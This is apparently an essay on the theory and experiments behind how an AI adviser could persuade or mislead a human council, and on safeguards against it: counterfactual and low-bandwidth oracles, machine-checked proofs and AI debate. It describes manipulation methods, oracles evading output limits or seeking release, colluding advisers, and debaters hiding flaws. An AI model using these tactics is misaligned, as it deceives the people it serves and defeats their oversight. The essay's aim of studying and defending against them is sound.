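The law required the prosecutor's reports to be honest. If he could say anything without penalty, he would claim guilt every time. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) points out, a rational judge who knew this would ignore him and always acquit.

An adviser can still convey some information when its interests differ slightly from those of the party it advises. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in 1982 in a model of what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that nobody can verify and that don't themselves affect either side's payoff. Suppose the council asks how long to delay the launch. The best delay could be anything from 0 to 100 years, with every length equally likely, and only the adviser knows it. The council wants the best delay, while the adviser always prefers one ten years shorter. Each side's loss is the square of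 the gap between the actual delay and the one it prefers.

If the council took exact figures at face value, the adviser would subtract ten years. If the council added ten years to correct for this, the adviser would subtract twenty. The adviser therefore cannot credibly report an exact figure, but it can credibly report a range. Even if it knows the best delay to the day, it can at most tell the council whether that delay is more or less than 70 years. The council responds with the middle of the range, 85 or 35 years. When the best delay is exactly 70 years, the adviser wants 60, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers the 85-year response when the best delay is longer than 70 years and the 35-year response when it is shorter, so it has no reason to misreport. If the adviser wanted a delay at least 25 years shorter than the best one, it could not credibly tell the council anything.

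So a wary council protects itself but loses most of what the adviser knows. The council also has to know how far the adviser's aims differ from its own. If it wrongly believed the aims were identical, the adviser would subtract ten years each time and get what it wanted.

Advice often falls between these extremes, because an adviser can prove some things and stay silent about others. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) studies a persuader who privately runs experiments and then chooses which verifiable results to disclose. The listener doesn't know how many experiments the persuader could run, so she can't tell whether she has seen every result. Under general conditions, the persuader still does as well as if it could commit to a method in advance, like the prosecutor. Requiring every disclosed result to be genuine therefore doesn't by itself push an adviser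 below the *m*/*t* limit.

### Listeners who misjudge the evidence

The limit depends on the listener updating correctly on what she hears and understanding how the adviser selects it. She can be unsure which of several methods the adviser uses. As long as she gives each method the right probability, her updated beliefs will still average to her prior beliefs. The limit can fail if she is wrong in a predictable direction.

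The selective charter briefing was an example of this. Ten similar studies supporting the 1 per cent claim, each doubling a member's odds, would raise her belief in it above 90 per cent. An adviser with enough genuine studies to choose from can nearly always find ten that support the claim, so its success rate rises from at most 1.1 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

People could try to learn an adviser's methods from its past behaviour. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) analyses a judge who has only a limited sample from which to estimate how often a prosecutor misleads her. A little uncertainty helps her. When she knows the prosecutor's method exactly, he misleads her as often as she will tolerate. When she has to estimate it, he risks looking worse than he is, so he stays below that limit and gives her better information. But learning from past messages works only if they resemble future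 ones, and they would not if an adviser lied only where nobody could check.

De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study persuaders who know that their listener updates her beliefs incorrectly. They find that, for a large class of errors, her belief is a fixed distortion of the correct one. A persuader can then work out which correct belief will produce the distorted belief it needs, and plan as it would for a listener who updates correctly.

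One common error is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how likely a claim was before the new evidence. If that probability was 1 per cent, the starting odds were 1 to 99. In a standard formula, a member who gives these odds half their proper weight uses their square root, so she behaves as if they were about 1 to 10. If she ignores them completely, she behaves as if they were even. Another error is correlation neglect, which means treating repeated evidence as independent. Suppose a study always favours the claim if the claim is true, and does so half the time if it is false. A favourable result should double her odds, but if she makes this error and the same result reaches her through ten sources that seem unrelated, she doubles them ten times.

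Applied to the 1 per cent claim and the 90 per cent threshold, these errors give the following results.

| How the member updates | How often an adviser can get her to act | Share of those actions based on a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1.1% | 10% |
| Gives the starting odds half weight | 2.1% | 53% |
| Ignores the starting odds | 12% | 92% |
| Counts one study ten times | 50% | 98% |
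| Moves only 80% of the way to the correct belief | Never | None |

Base-rate neglect weakens the limit about tenfold at worst, while correlation neglect nearly removes it. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy and colleagues that a persuader can get close to its ideal outcome when the listener has correlation neglect. The politician whose AI turned her against her aide was vulnerable to this error. A council could protect itself by tracing each piece of evidence to its original source, which is easier than judging whether the claim is true.

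The stubborn member in the last row is safe from manipulation, but she would also refuse to act on conclusive proof, because her belief would stop at about 80 per cent. More generally, de Clippel and Zhang show that, within the class they study, whether correct updating is better or worse for the persuader than a given error depends on what each side wants.

Azrieli and Das find that, in many of the standard settings, a persuader can gain by releasing information in stages to a listener who updates their beliefs incorrectly. This is a reason to limit contact with an adviser, but it applies only because people reason imperfectly.

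### New interpretations of known facts

A perfect reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from the facts she knows, so an adviser could not change her mind by explaining them. Real council members want an adviser largely because they need such explanations. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who supply an interpretation of the facts without changing them. The listener adopts this interpretation if it makes the observed facts more probable than her own does.

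In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially regards every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely and assumes, correctly, that one fixed rate applies to all the startups. A standard formula then adds one to the successes and two to the attempts, which puts the next startup's chance of success at (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57 per cent.

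A persuader who wants the investor to invest tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups, all successes, matter. On that account, her estimate of the success rate rises to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 per cent. She decides whether to believe it by comparing how well each story predicts the record. With one fixed but unknown rate, the chance of two failures followed by three successes is 1 in 60, or 1.7 per cent. With a fresh rate after the second failure, the chance of the two failures is 1 in 3 and the chance of the three successes is 1 in 4, so the chance of both is 1 in 12, or 8.3 per cent. The persuader's story is false, but it fits the record five times as well, so she accepts it. She doesn't allow for the persuader having chosen where to put the break after seeing the results. If she were willing to consider any interpretation, the persuader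 could raise her estimate to 99 per cent.

The belief that a persuader can induce is limited here too. It is at most the listener's starting belief divided by the probability of the facts under the listener's own interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with Pat, who will invest in a fund only if he is at least 50 per cent sure that it is good. He starts at 20 per cent and learns that the fund had high returns last year, which he thought had a 35 per cent chance. A broker can raise his belief to at most 20/35, or 57 per cent, so Pat can end up investing. If he had started at 10 per cent, no interpretation of that one fact would have persuaded him.

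For the council member, the calculation again gives 1.1 per cent, but the number now limits which facts the adviser can use. To take her from 1 to 90 per cent, the adviser needs facts that had at most a 1.1 per cent chance of occurring on her own interpretation. This limit is less reassuring because such facts are easy to find. Any long record is improbable in its details, and even the exact order of ten coin flips has a probability of only about 0.1 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that more data gives a persuader more freedom if people can interpret the data in many ways, and less if it has only one accepted meaning. Giving the council a longer history of human settlements could therefore make the council easier to mislead.

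The listener in this model is very naive. She invents no interpretations of her own and does not discount those from an interested party. The paper reports that its main results survive qualitatively when listeners demand a better fit from biased experts. A larger uncertainty is how many interpretations real people would take seriously, which the model takes as given. They might dismiss a contrived story however well it fits, but a capable adviser would probably be good at finding stories that don't seem contrived. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats producing persuasive messages as a computing problem whose difficulty depends on the natural or artificial resources it takes, and an advanced AI would have plenty of those.

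The theory suggests some precautions. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader does better when it can send each listener a private, tailored message, because a story that everyone hears has to fit everyone's beliefs. The council could therefore require the adviser to give all twelve members the same briefing. It could also ask the adviser what each possible result of a study would mean before anyone sees the result. Aina's *Tailored Stories* derives limits on how far a persuader can manipulate beliefs when it has to supply its interpretations in advance.

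### When rival advisers bring out the truth

A rival adviser is supposed to supply what the first one leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between advisers who can prove their claims reveals all the relevant information.

A sophisticated listener may not need a second adviser. Suppose the council knows that its adviser holds forty charter studies and wants charters to look stable. If the adviser shows only eight favourable studies, the council should assume that the other thirty-two are unfavourable. The adviser therefore gains by showing every favourable study it has. If twenty are favourable, the council sees all twenty and correctly infers that charters decayed in the rest. This works only if the council knows what evidence exists and what the adviser wants.

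Milgrom and Roberts find that when the listener is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition among advisers is not generally enough, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Even a member who takes everything at face value will then hear about the twenty decayed charters, because the rival adviser gains by telling her.

The courtroom example shows why opposition matters. If the trial also has a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal and can run any investigation the prosecutor can, neither side can hide what the other reveals. By revealing the whole truth, the prosecutor can guarantee a conviction rate of at least 30 per cent and the defence can stop it going higher, so the rate ends up at 30 per cent. If the second lawyer were another prosecutor, both would be content with 60 per cent and neither would want to reveal more. Two advisers that both favour a launch are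 in the same position, even if different companies built them.

Opposition on one question may also not be enough to prevent collusion. If rivals advise the council on hundreds of questions, one could keep quiet about charters in exchange for the other keeping quiet about the ships. They would not need an explicit agreement if each could learn that the other will keep quiet in return.

Access to evidence is just as important. The defence lawyer could counter the prosecutor because he could run the same tests. If only the first adviser can run the simulation behind a forecast, its rival can dispute the forecast but can't show what the simulation left out. AI advisers built in similar ways may also share errors, which neither could then correct.

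A fair contest between advisers can also fail if the council has too little time to hear all the evidence. Suppose two honest advisers with fully opposed aims both have access to all forty studies, and that charters held in thirty and decayed in ten. If each study doubles or halves the odds, as assumed earlier, the full record favours stability by about a million to one. But if the council lets each adviser present only eight studies, it sees eight on each side, and a member who takes them at face value stays at even odds.

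In the laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), people behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Two senders together revealed more information than one did, and receivers earned more as a result, but competition did not lead to full disclosure.

Rivalry works much less well when advisers compete over what known facts mean than when the dispute is about missing facts. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, the listener adopts the story that best fits the known facts, and the best-fitting stories make the past look inevitable. An inevitable past teaches her little, so competition tends to leave her close to her initial belief. This would help protect the council from a false radical claim, but it would make a true one just as hard to establish. The investor prefers the false account of the entrepreneur to the true one because it fits better, so even an adviser that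 wants her to have accurate beliefs may do better by telling her a different false story that happens to lead to them.

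## Formal results on short answers and checkable answers

Listeners who misjudge evidence need protection that doesn't depend on their reasoning. One approach is to let the adviser say very little. Another is to put no limit on how much it says, but accept an answer only if a fixed procedure can check it.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a deliberately bad case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would give such an answer to every question.

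Their counterfactual oracle removes the incentive. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally triggers an "erasure", which permanently hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the actual outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle accordingly. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward, and its operators shut it down before anyone reads the answer.

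The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that makes an honest estimate the best answer. One such rule is minus the squared error. If *F* is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an answer of 5 scores −25 on average and an answer of 10 scores −50. The reward is 0 whenever someone reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads that answer.

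This also removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction could bankrupt the company and so be scored as fully accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 would therefore earn 10.5 if the public saw a forecast of 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts could score perfectly by predicting 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but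 not on published ones.

The same design handles the council member who would become cynical if the oracle predicted cynicism and generous if it predicted generosity. The oracle can't choose between those two predictions, because it is scored on what she does when she hears neither.

But the automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate, and the question must be precise enough for it to score. If the council asks whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after an erasure. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, or the first one's answer will describe a world that the second has influenced. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model, where people always see a blank screen. Nobody then loses a real answer, but the system has to predict how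 people would respond to a blank screen without ever having seen them do so.

The most demanding assumption is that the oracle cares only about the reward for the current question. An adviser that favours a launch for some other reason loses nothing by writing a misleading briefing when its reward is zero anyway, and the design doesn't limit what it can write. So a counterfactual oracle is not a full structural safeguard.

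### Limiting the number of possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list of answers that people believe are all safe. If it has to pick which of *N* companies' shares will do best next week, the reward could be (*N* − rank)/(*N* − 1), which gives 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for the worst. The reward can also depend on opinion. For example, a funder could pay for the research project that the oracle picked and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its project turned out.

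People read these answers, so self-fulfilling predictions are possible again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. But a short list of answers gives some protection even if the adviser's aims are unknown, and a simple calculation shows how much.

Suppose someone picks one of the *N* messages at random and gives it to the council as the adviser's answer. Let *p* be the probability that this causes harm. Then *p* is the average of the messages' individual probabilities of harm, so those probabilities add up to *Np*. None of them can be larger than their total, so even the most harmful message causes harm with probability at most *Np*.

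Even if the adviser knows more than the council and chooses a different message in each situation, it can cause harm only when at least one message on the list would be harmful. The probability of that is also at most *Np*. Like the *m*/*t* limit, this limit holds however intelligent the adviser is.

It does require the council to react to the random message exactly as it would if the adviser had chosen it. The list must also include everything the adviser can vary. If the adviser can choose which second of a minute to reply in, it has sixty times as many possible messages as the list contains.

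Three cases show when the limit is useful:

- The council asks which of eight launch dates is best, after engineers have checked them all. If a random date would cause harm with probability one in a million, the adviser's choice causes harm with probability at most eight in a million.
- The council asks which of eight charters to adopt, and one of them would lead to tyranny. A random choice is disastrous one time in eight, so the limit is 8 × 1/8, or 1. An adviser that wants tyranny simply picks that charter, and the shortness of its answer gives no protection.
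- The council asks for a page of advice. With 500 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible pages. Nearly all are gibberish, so *p* is tiny. But if even one page is certain to cause harm, *p* is at least 1/*N*, and the limit is again 1.

The limit on free text is therefore useful only if people already know that no page is dangerous, which is what they wanted to find out. The protection runs out long before a full page. If *p* is one in a million, the limit reaches 1 at a million possible messages, and two words from that vocabulary are enough to make that many. Researchers have tested an AI whose messages were kept to the length of human ones, but those are still far too long for this kind of protection.

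In practice, the council should list an option only if it would be willing to choose from the list by lot. A good adviser can then do better than the lottery, and a bad one can raise the risk of harm by a factor of at most *N*. The bad adviser could still pick the least good of eight acceptable options, since *p* covers only what the council has defined as harm.

#### Repeated questions and lists the adviser wrote

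If the council asks ten questions like the one about launch dates, and each answer can cause harm only on its own, the limits add up to 80 in a million. If the answers can also cause harm in combination, the council has to treat all ten as one of 8¹⁰ (about a billion) possible messages, and *p* becomes the probability that a random sequence of ten answers causes harm. One yes-or-no answer a week for a year gives 2⁵² possible sequences, or about 4.5 quadrillion.

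Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how two oracles could get around a limit on message length. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't check either half alone, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second. This assumes that each oracle cares only about its own reward. A council that doesn't trust its adviser's aims can't count on that, so it should also limit the total number of bits it accepts over the year.

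A list the adviser wrote gives much weaker protection. The adviser could make all eight options disastrous, so *p* could be 1 before anyone chooses. The list has to come from people the adviser has not influenced. That may be difficult after months of conversation, because even charters the members drafted themselves may contain the adviser's ideas.

### Answers that a fixed procedure can check

A long answer is less dangerous if people can check it without having to judge whether it is convincing. Suppose an adviser claims that 8,633 is not prime and gives the factors 89 and 97. Anyone can multiply them to confirm the claim. If the number were prime, no adviser could supply such factors, because none would exist. A sound proof procedure likewise accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, however clever the prover is.

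Computer scientists have extended this idea to interactive proofs, in which a checker questions the prover and uses chance to catch a liar. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to her, and the adviser says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, the adviser could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. If it does get twenty right, she can be confident that the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference. The coin toss must be secret and truly random, because if she chose when to swap, an adviser that predicts people well might pass by predicting her choices.

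Mathematicians can now have a computer check every step of a very long proof by writing it in a language such as Lean. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints produced with an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but was concerned about the ones without Lean proofs.

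Later that month, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof runs to 1,147 pages and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Unlike a Lean check, their verdict would be a human judgment, which a persuasive system might influence.

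#### What a machine check leaves to people

A machine check covers only the formal proof, not any explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a false proof of a true statement, that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 when the right value is 1. They then asked a chatbot to turn the argument into Lean. It corrected the factorisation without preserving their argument, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who knew only that the proof had passed might have trusted the false version.

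Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem. OpenAI told journalists that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

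A verified theorem can lend undeserved credibility to the adviser's explanation of it. One solution is for the council to read neither the explanation nor the proof. The members write the statement they want proved, the adviser sends its proof to the checker, and the members see only whether it passed. This is safer than an ordinary yes-or-no answer because the adviser can withhold a proof of a true statement but cannot get a false one accepted.

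Someone must also make sure that the checker works and that the proof doesn't add assumptions. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" makes the checker accept a step without proof, so a reliable check has to reject any file that uses it.

The harder task is deciding whether the formal statement means what the council intended. Suppose the members want a guarantee that no faction can rule a settlement for ever. A programmer writes this as "for every faction, there is at least one day on which it holds fewer than half the seats." A charter that let one faction rule for ever, apart from a single day, would satisfy that statement, so even a valid proof of it would be worthless to the members.

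Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always decide whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation into a formal language. This would be true even if the program could predict whether any other program will eventually stop, which is itself impossible. But the result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from checking one short statement carefully, and a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

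### Debate as a proof procedure

Some true claims have no short proof. If a chess player claims that White can force a win from some position, a single winning game doesn't prove it, because Black could have played differently. Beating an opponent who is good enough to find Black's best replies is more convincing evidence. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied this idea to AI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In their proposal, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge rewards the winner.

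Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can score in time. Everitt and colleagues give the example of advice on how to have a healthy climate in 100 years. People could follow the advice and wait a century to see whether it was right, but by then it would be too late to correct it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how a debate can reduce a large question to a small one. In its example, one AI writes a long, complex change to some software, and a second AI claims that one function gives the wrong value for a particular input. The first AI traces the calculation step by step, and the second disputes a step that depends on an outside library. The disagreement comes down to which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the software.

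In the 2018 theory, a judge who can do only quick calculations can correctly settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would take an enormous amount of time. The theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if the answer depends on all *n* bits of a question, a judge who uses random checks must read at least on the order of log *n* bits of the debate. For a question a million bits long, that is on the order of 20 bits.

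The theory also assumes that human judgment is a fixed procedure that gives the same answer to the same simple question, no matter who has argued about it. An adviser with unlimited advantage would break this assumption, because it could make the judge misread even a version number. The assumption is more plausible for an adviser with a strong advantage, because a debate is supposed to end on a question that people can check. A council could make the assumption safer by giving the final question to someone who has not seen the debate or spoken to either adviser.

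Even a few bad rulings could matter if developers use debates to train the adviser. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems where the best possible learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least a constant multiple of *dk* if the judge is wrong in *k* rounds. In ordinary online learning, *k* wrong labels add roughly *k* mistakes plus a smaller amount. These problems are worst cases, so debates on ordinary topics may be less sensitive to wrong rulings.

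#### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate also has a weakness that would remain even with a perfect judge. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know that there is a flaw but neither can find it. In her example, a huge number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent must choose a range to challenge, then a smaller range within that, and so on. The opponent knows the claim is false, but will almost certainly challenge the wrong range and lose.

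An adviser could do the same with a long argument for a charter. The argument might have a thousand plausible steps and a false conclusion, and an honest rival might be unable to say which step was wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so a system might learn to produce them because they win.

Their prover-estimator debate changes the honest critic's task. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and an estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to the size of his error.

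Suppose Alice divides a claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way at the next level, the error falls to about one point. She gains almost nothing, then, from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts.

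An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't produce a large doubt about the whole. If she has only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects it. The original preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers later found and corrected the error. Proofs about safeguards can contain the same kinds of mistakes as other proofs, so they would also benefit from machine checking.

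This guarantee is an average over many questions, so it offers little protection to a council making one irreversible decision. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that works for each individual question and makes honesty each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. Suppose the question is whether most of 99 papers are correct and support a claim, and Alice says that 66 do. If the true number is below 50, at least 17 of her 66 papers must be wrong or fail to support the claim. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her.

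If the argument has three levels like this, Bob picks one claim at each level and a person judges the last one. A single run has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so roughly 300 runs give a 99 per cent chance of catching it. Checking everything would mean examining about 970,000 claims at the lowest level.

If Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion. Bob can then win by pointing out how sensitive her argument is, even if all 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it only asks people for verdicts and assumes nothing else about how they judge.

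### Putting moral and strategic questions into checkable form

The council could divide its decision into parts and use a different method for each.

| Question | Possible method | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Can a minority of settlers change the charter? | Machine-checked proof about its voting rules | Whether the formal rules match the written ones |
| Which of eight launch dates is best? | Choice from a fixed list | Whether every date is acceptable |
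| How many test ships will fail next year? | Forecast from a counterfactual oracle | Whether those failures reveal much about a journey of centuries |
| Do most careful studies find that charters last? | Debate that samples individual studies | Whether each sampled study is sound, and whether a majority is the right standard |
| Can all the members' moral principles be true together? | Machine-checked proof that they conflict | Which principle to give up |

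The last row is probably the most that formal proof can offer on values. For example, Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that with at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions that each seem reasonable. Anyone who accepts all the conditions must therefore reject one, but the proof doesn't establish which. The adviser could also be selective here, as it was with the charter studies, for instance by proving contradictions only among the principles of members who oppose the launch. The council should therefore decide which sets of principles to test.

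Debate could go further with moral questions, but many moral arguments work only if every premise is true. If an argument has twenty premises, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 36 per cent. A protocol that rejects sensitive arguments would tend to reject such an argument even if its conclusion were correct. Anyone judging the premises would also need moral views that the adviser had not already changed, which would exclude most members by the end of the year.

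Limiting the adviser to short or checkable answers loses the most usefulness before anyone asks a formal question. The council wants an adviser partly because it may think of a ninth charter, notice a group of future people everyone has overlooked, or explain why the members are asking the wrong question. None of these fits on a list written in advance, and a proof checker can't test whether a new idea matters. A small team could read the adviser's unrestricted suggestions and turn the promising ones into lists and formal statements for the other members. But the adviser would then have to persuade only that team to get a dangerous option onto the list.

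## Experiments on how strongly AI persuades people

Experiments can help show how easily an adviser could win over that small team. In most experiments on AI persuasion, people state a view, exchange text messages with an AI for about ten minutes, and then state their view again. Researchers compare the change in their views with the change in a group that had no persuasive conversation.

### Contests with expert human persuaders

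*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or as a sport. Its four preregistered studies covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading AI models. People who talked to an AI moved about 13 points further toward the assigned position than a control group who had chatted about something non-political.

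| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | A tournament with about 13 conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, coached | About 8 hours of coaching as well | 9.7 | 4.1 |

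The human persuaders were strong. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 tournament entrants. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the issues that all the human groups argued. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All these groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

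During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not measurably improve. In the same analysis, the gap was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. The 4.6 in the table comes from a slightly different statistical model. No individual human did better than the AI's average, and the best, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points.

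The AI lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI systems to roughly the message length and speed of the coached debaters. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way. Without these limits, the AI normally answered in less than a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

A council could easily put the same limit on its adviser without having to detect manipulation. But the limit removes only the AI's advantage over expert humans. The slower AI was still about as persuasive as a coached international debater, and the council would talk to it almost every day.

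The fourth study measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. This result makes it less likely that people in the other studies were just saying what the researchers wanted to hear, although it is easy to give away part of an unexpected pound.

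Most of the influence had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A council that stopped talking to its adviser well before voting might therefore no longer believe much of what the adviser had persuaded it of, whether true or false.

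### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that helps explain where this ability comes from. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much information each model had about the person.

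Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion, while leading models already moved people by about 10.6 points. If that trend continued, moving the average person by 50 points would take about 25 more tenfold increases, so nobody would get a strong advantage just by building larger models. Further training after the main stage can matter more, as two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart.

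The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted which reply would change a person's mind most. The persuading model wrote at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one the second model scored highest. This is a small version of the training that Wei Dai feared. The method added 2.3 points to open-source models that started at 7.3, and made a small one at least as persuasive as GPT-4o was in August 2024. It added about 0.6 points to leading commercial models. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since their method chose only among replies to the same instructions.

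Instructions had a similar effect. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than that basic instruction: recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

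Personalisation added only about 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1. This counts against the idea that current systems persuade by finding each person's particular weaknesses. But the models had at most a person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and party. An adviser that had talked to a council member for a year would have far more information, and the experiment doesn't show how persuasive it could be with that information.

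Factual accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 466,769 claims using an AI fact-checker, which they validated against professionals, and found that 81 per cent were more accurate than not. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition.

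The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, so they may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An adviser that stopped lying might therefore lose little influence. Fact-checking would make the advice more accurate without necessarily making the adviser less able to steer the council, as happened with the accurate but selective briefing on charters.

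### False answers and hidden aims

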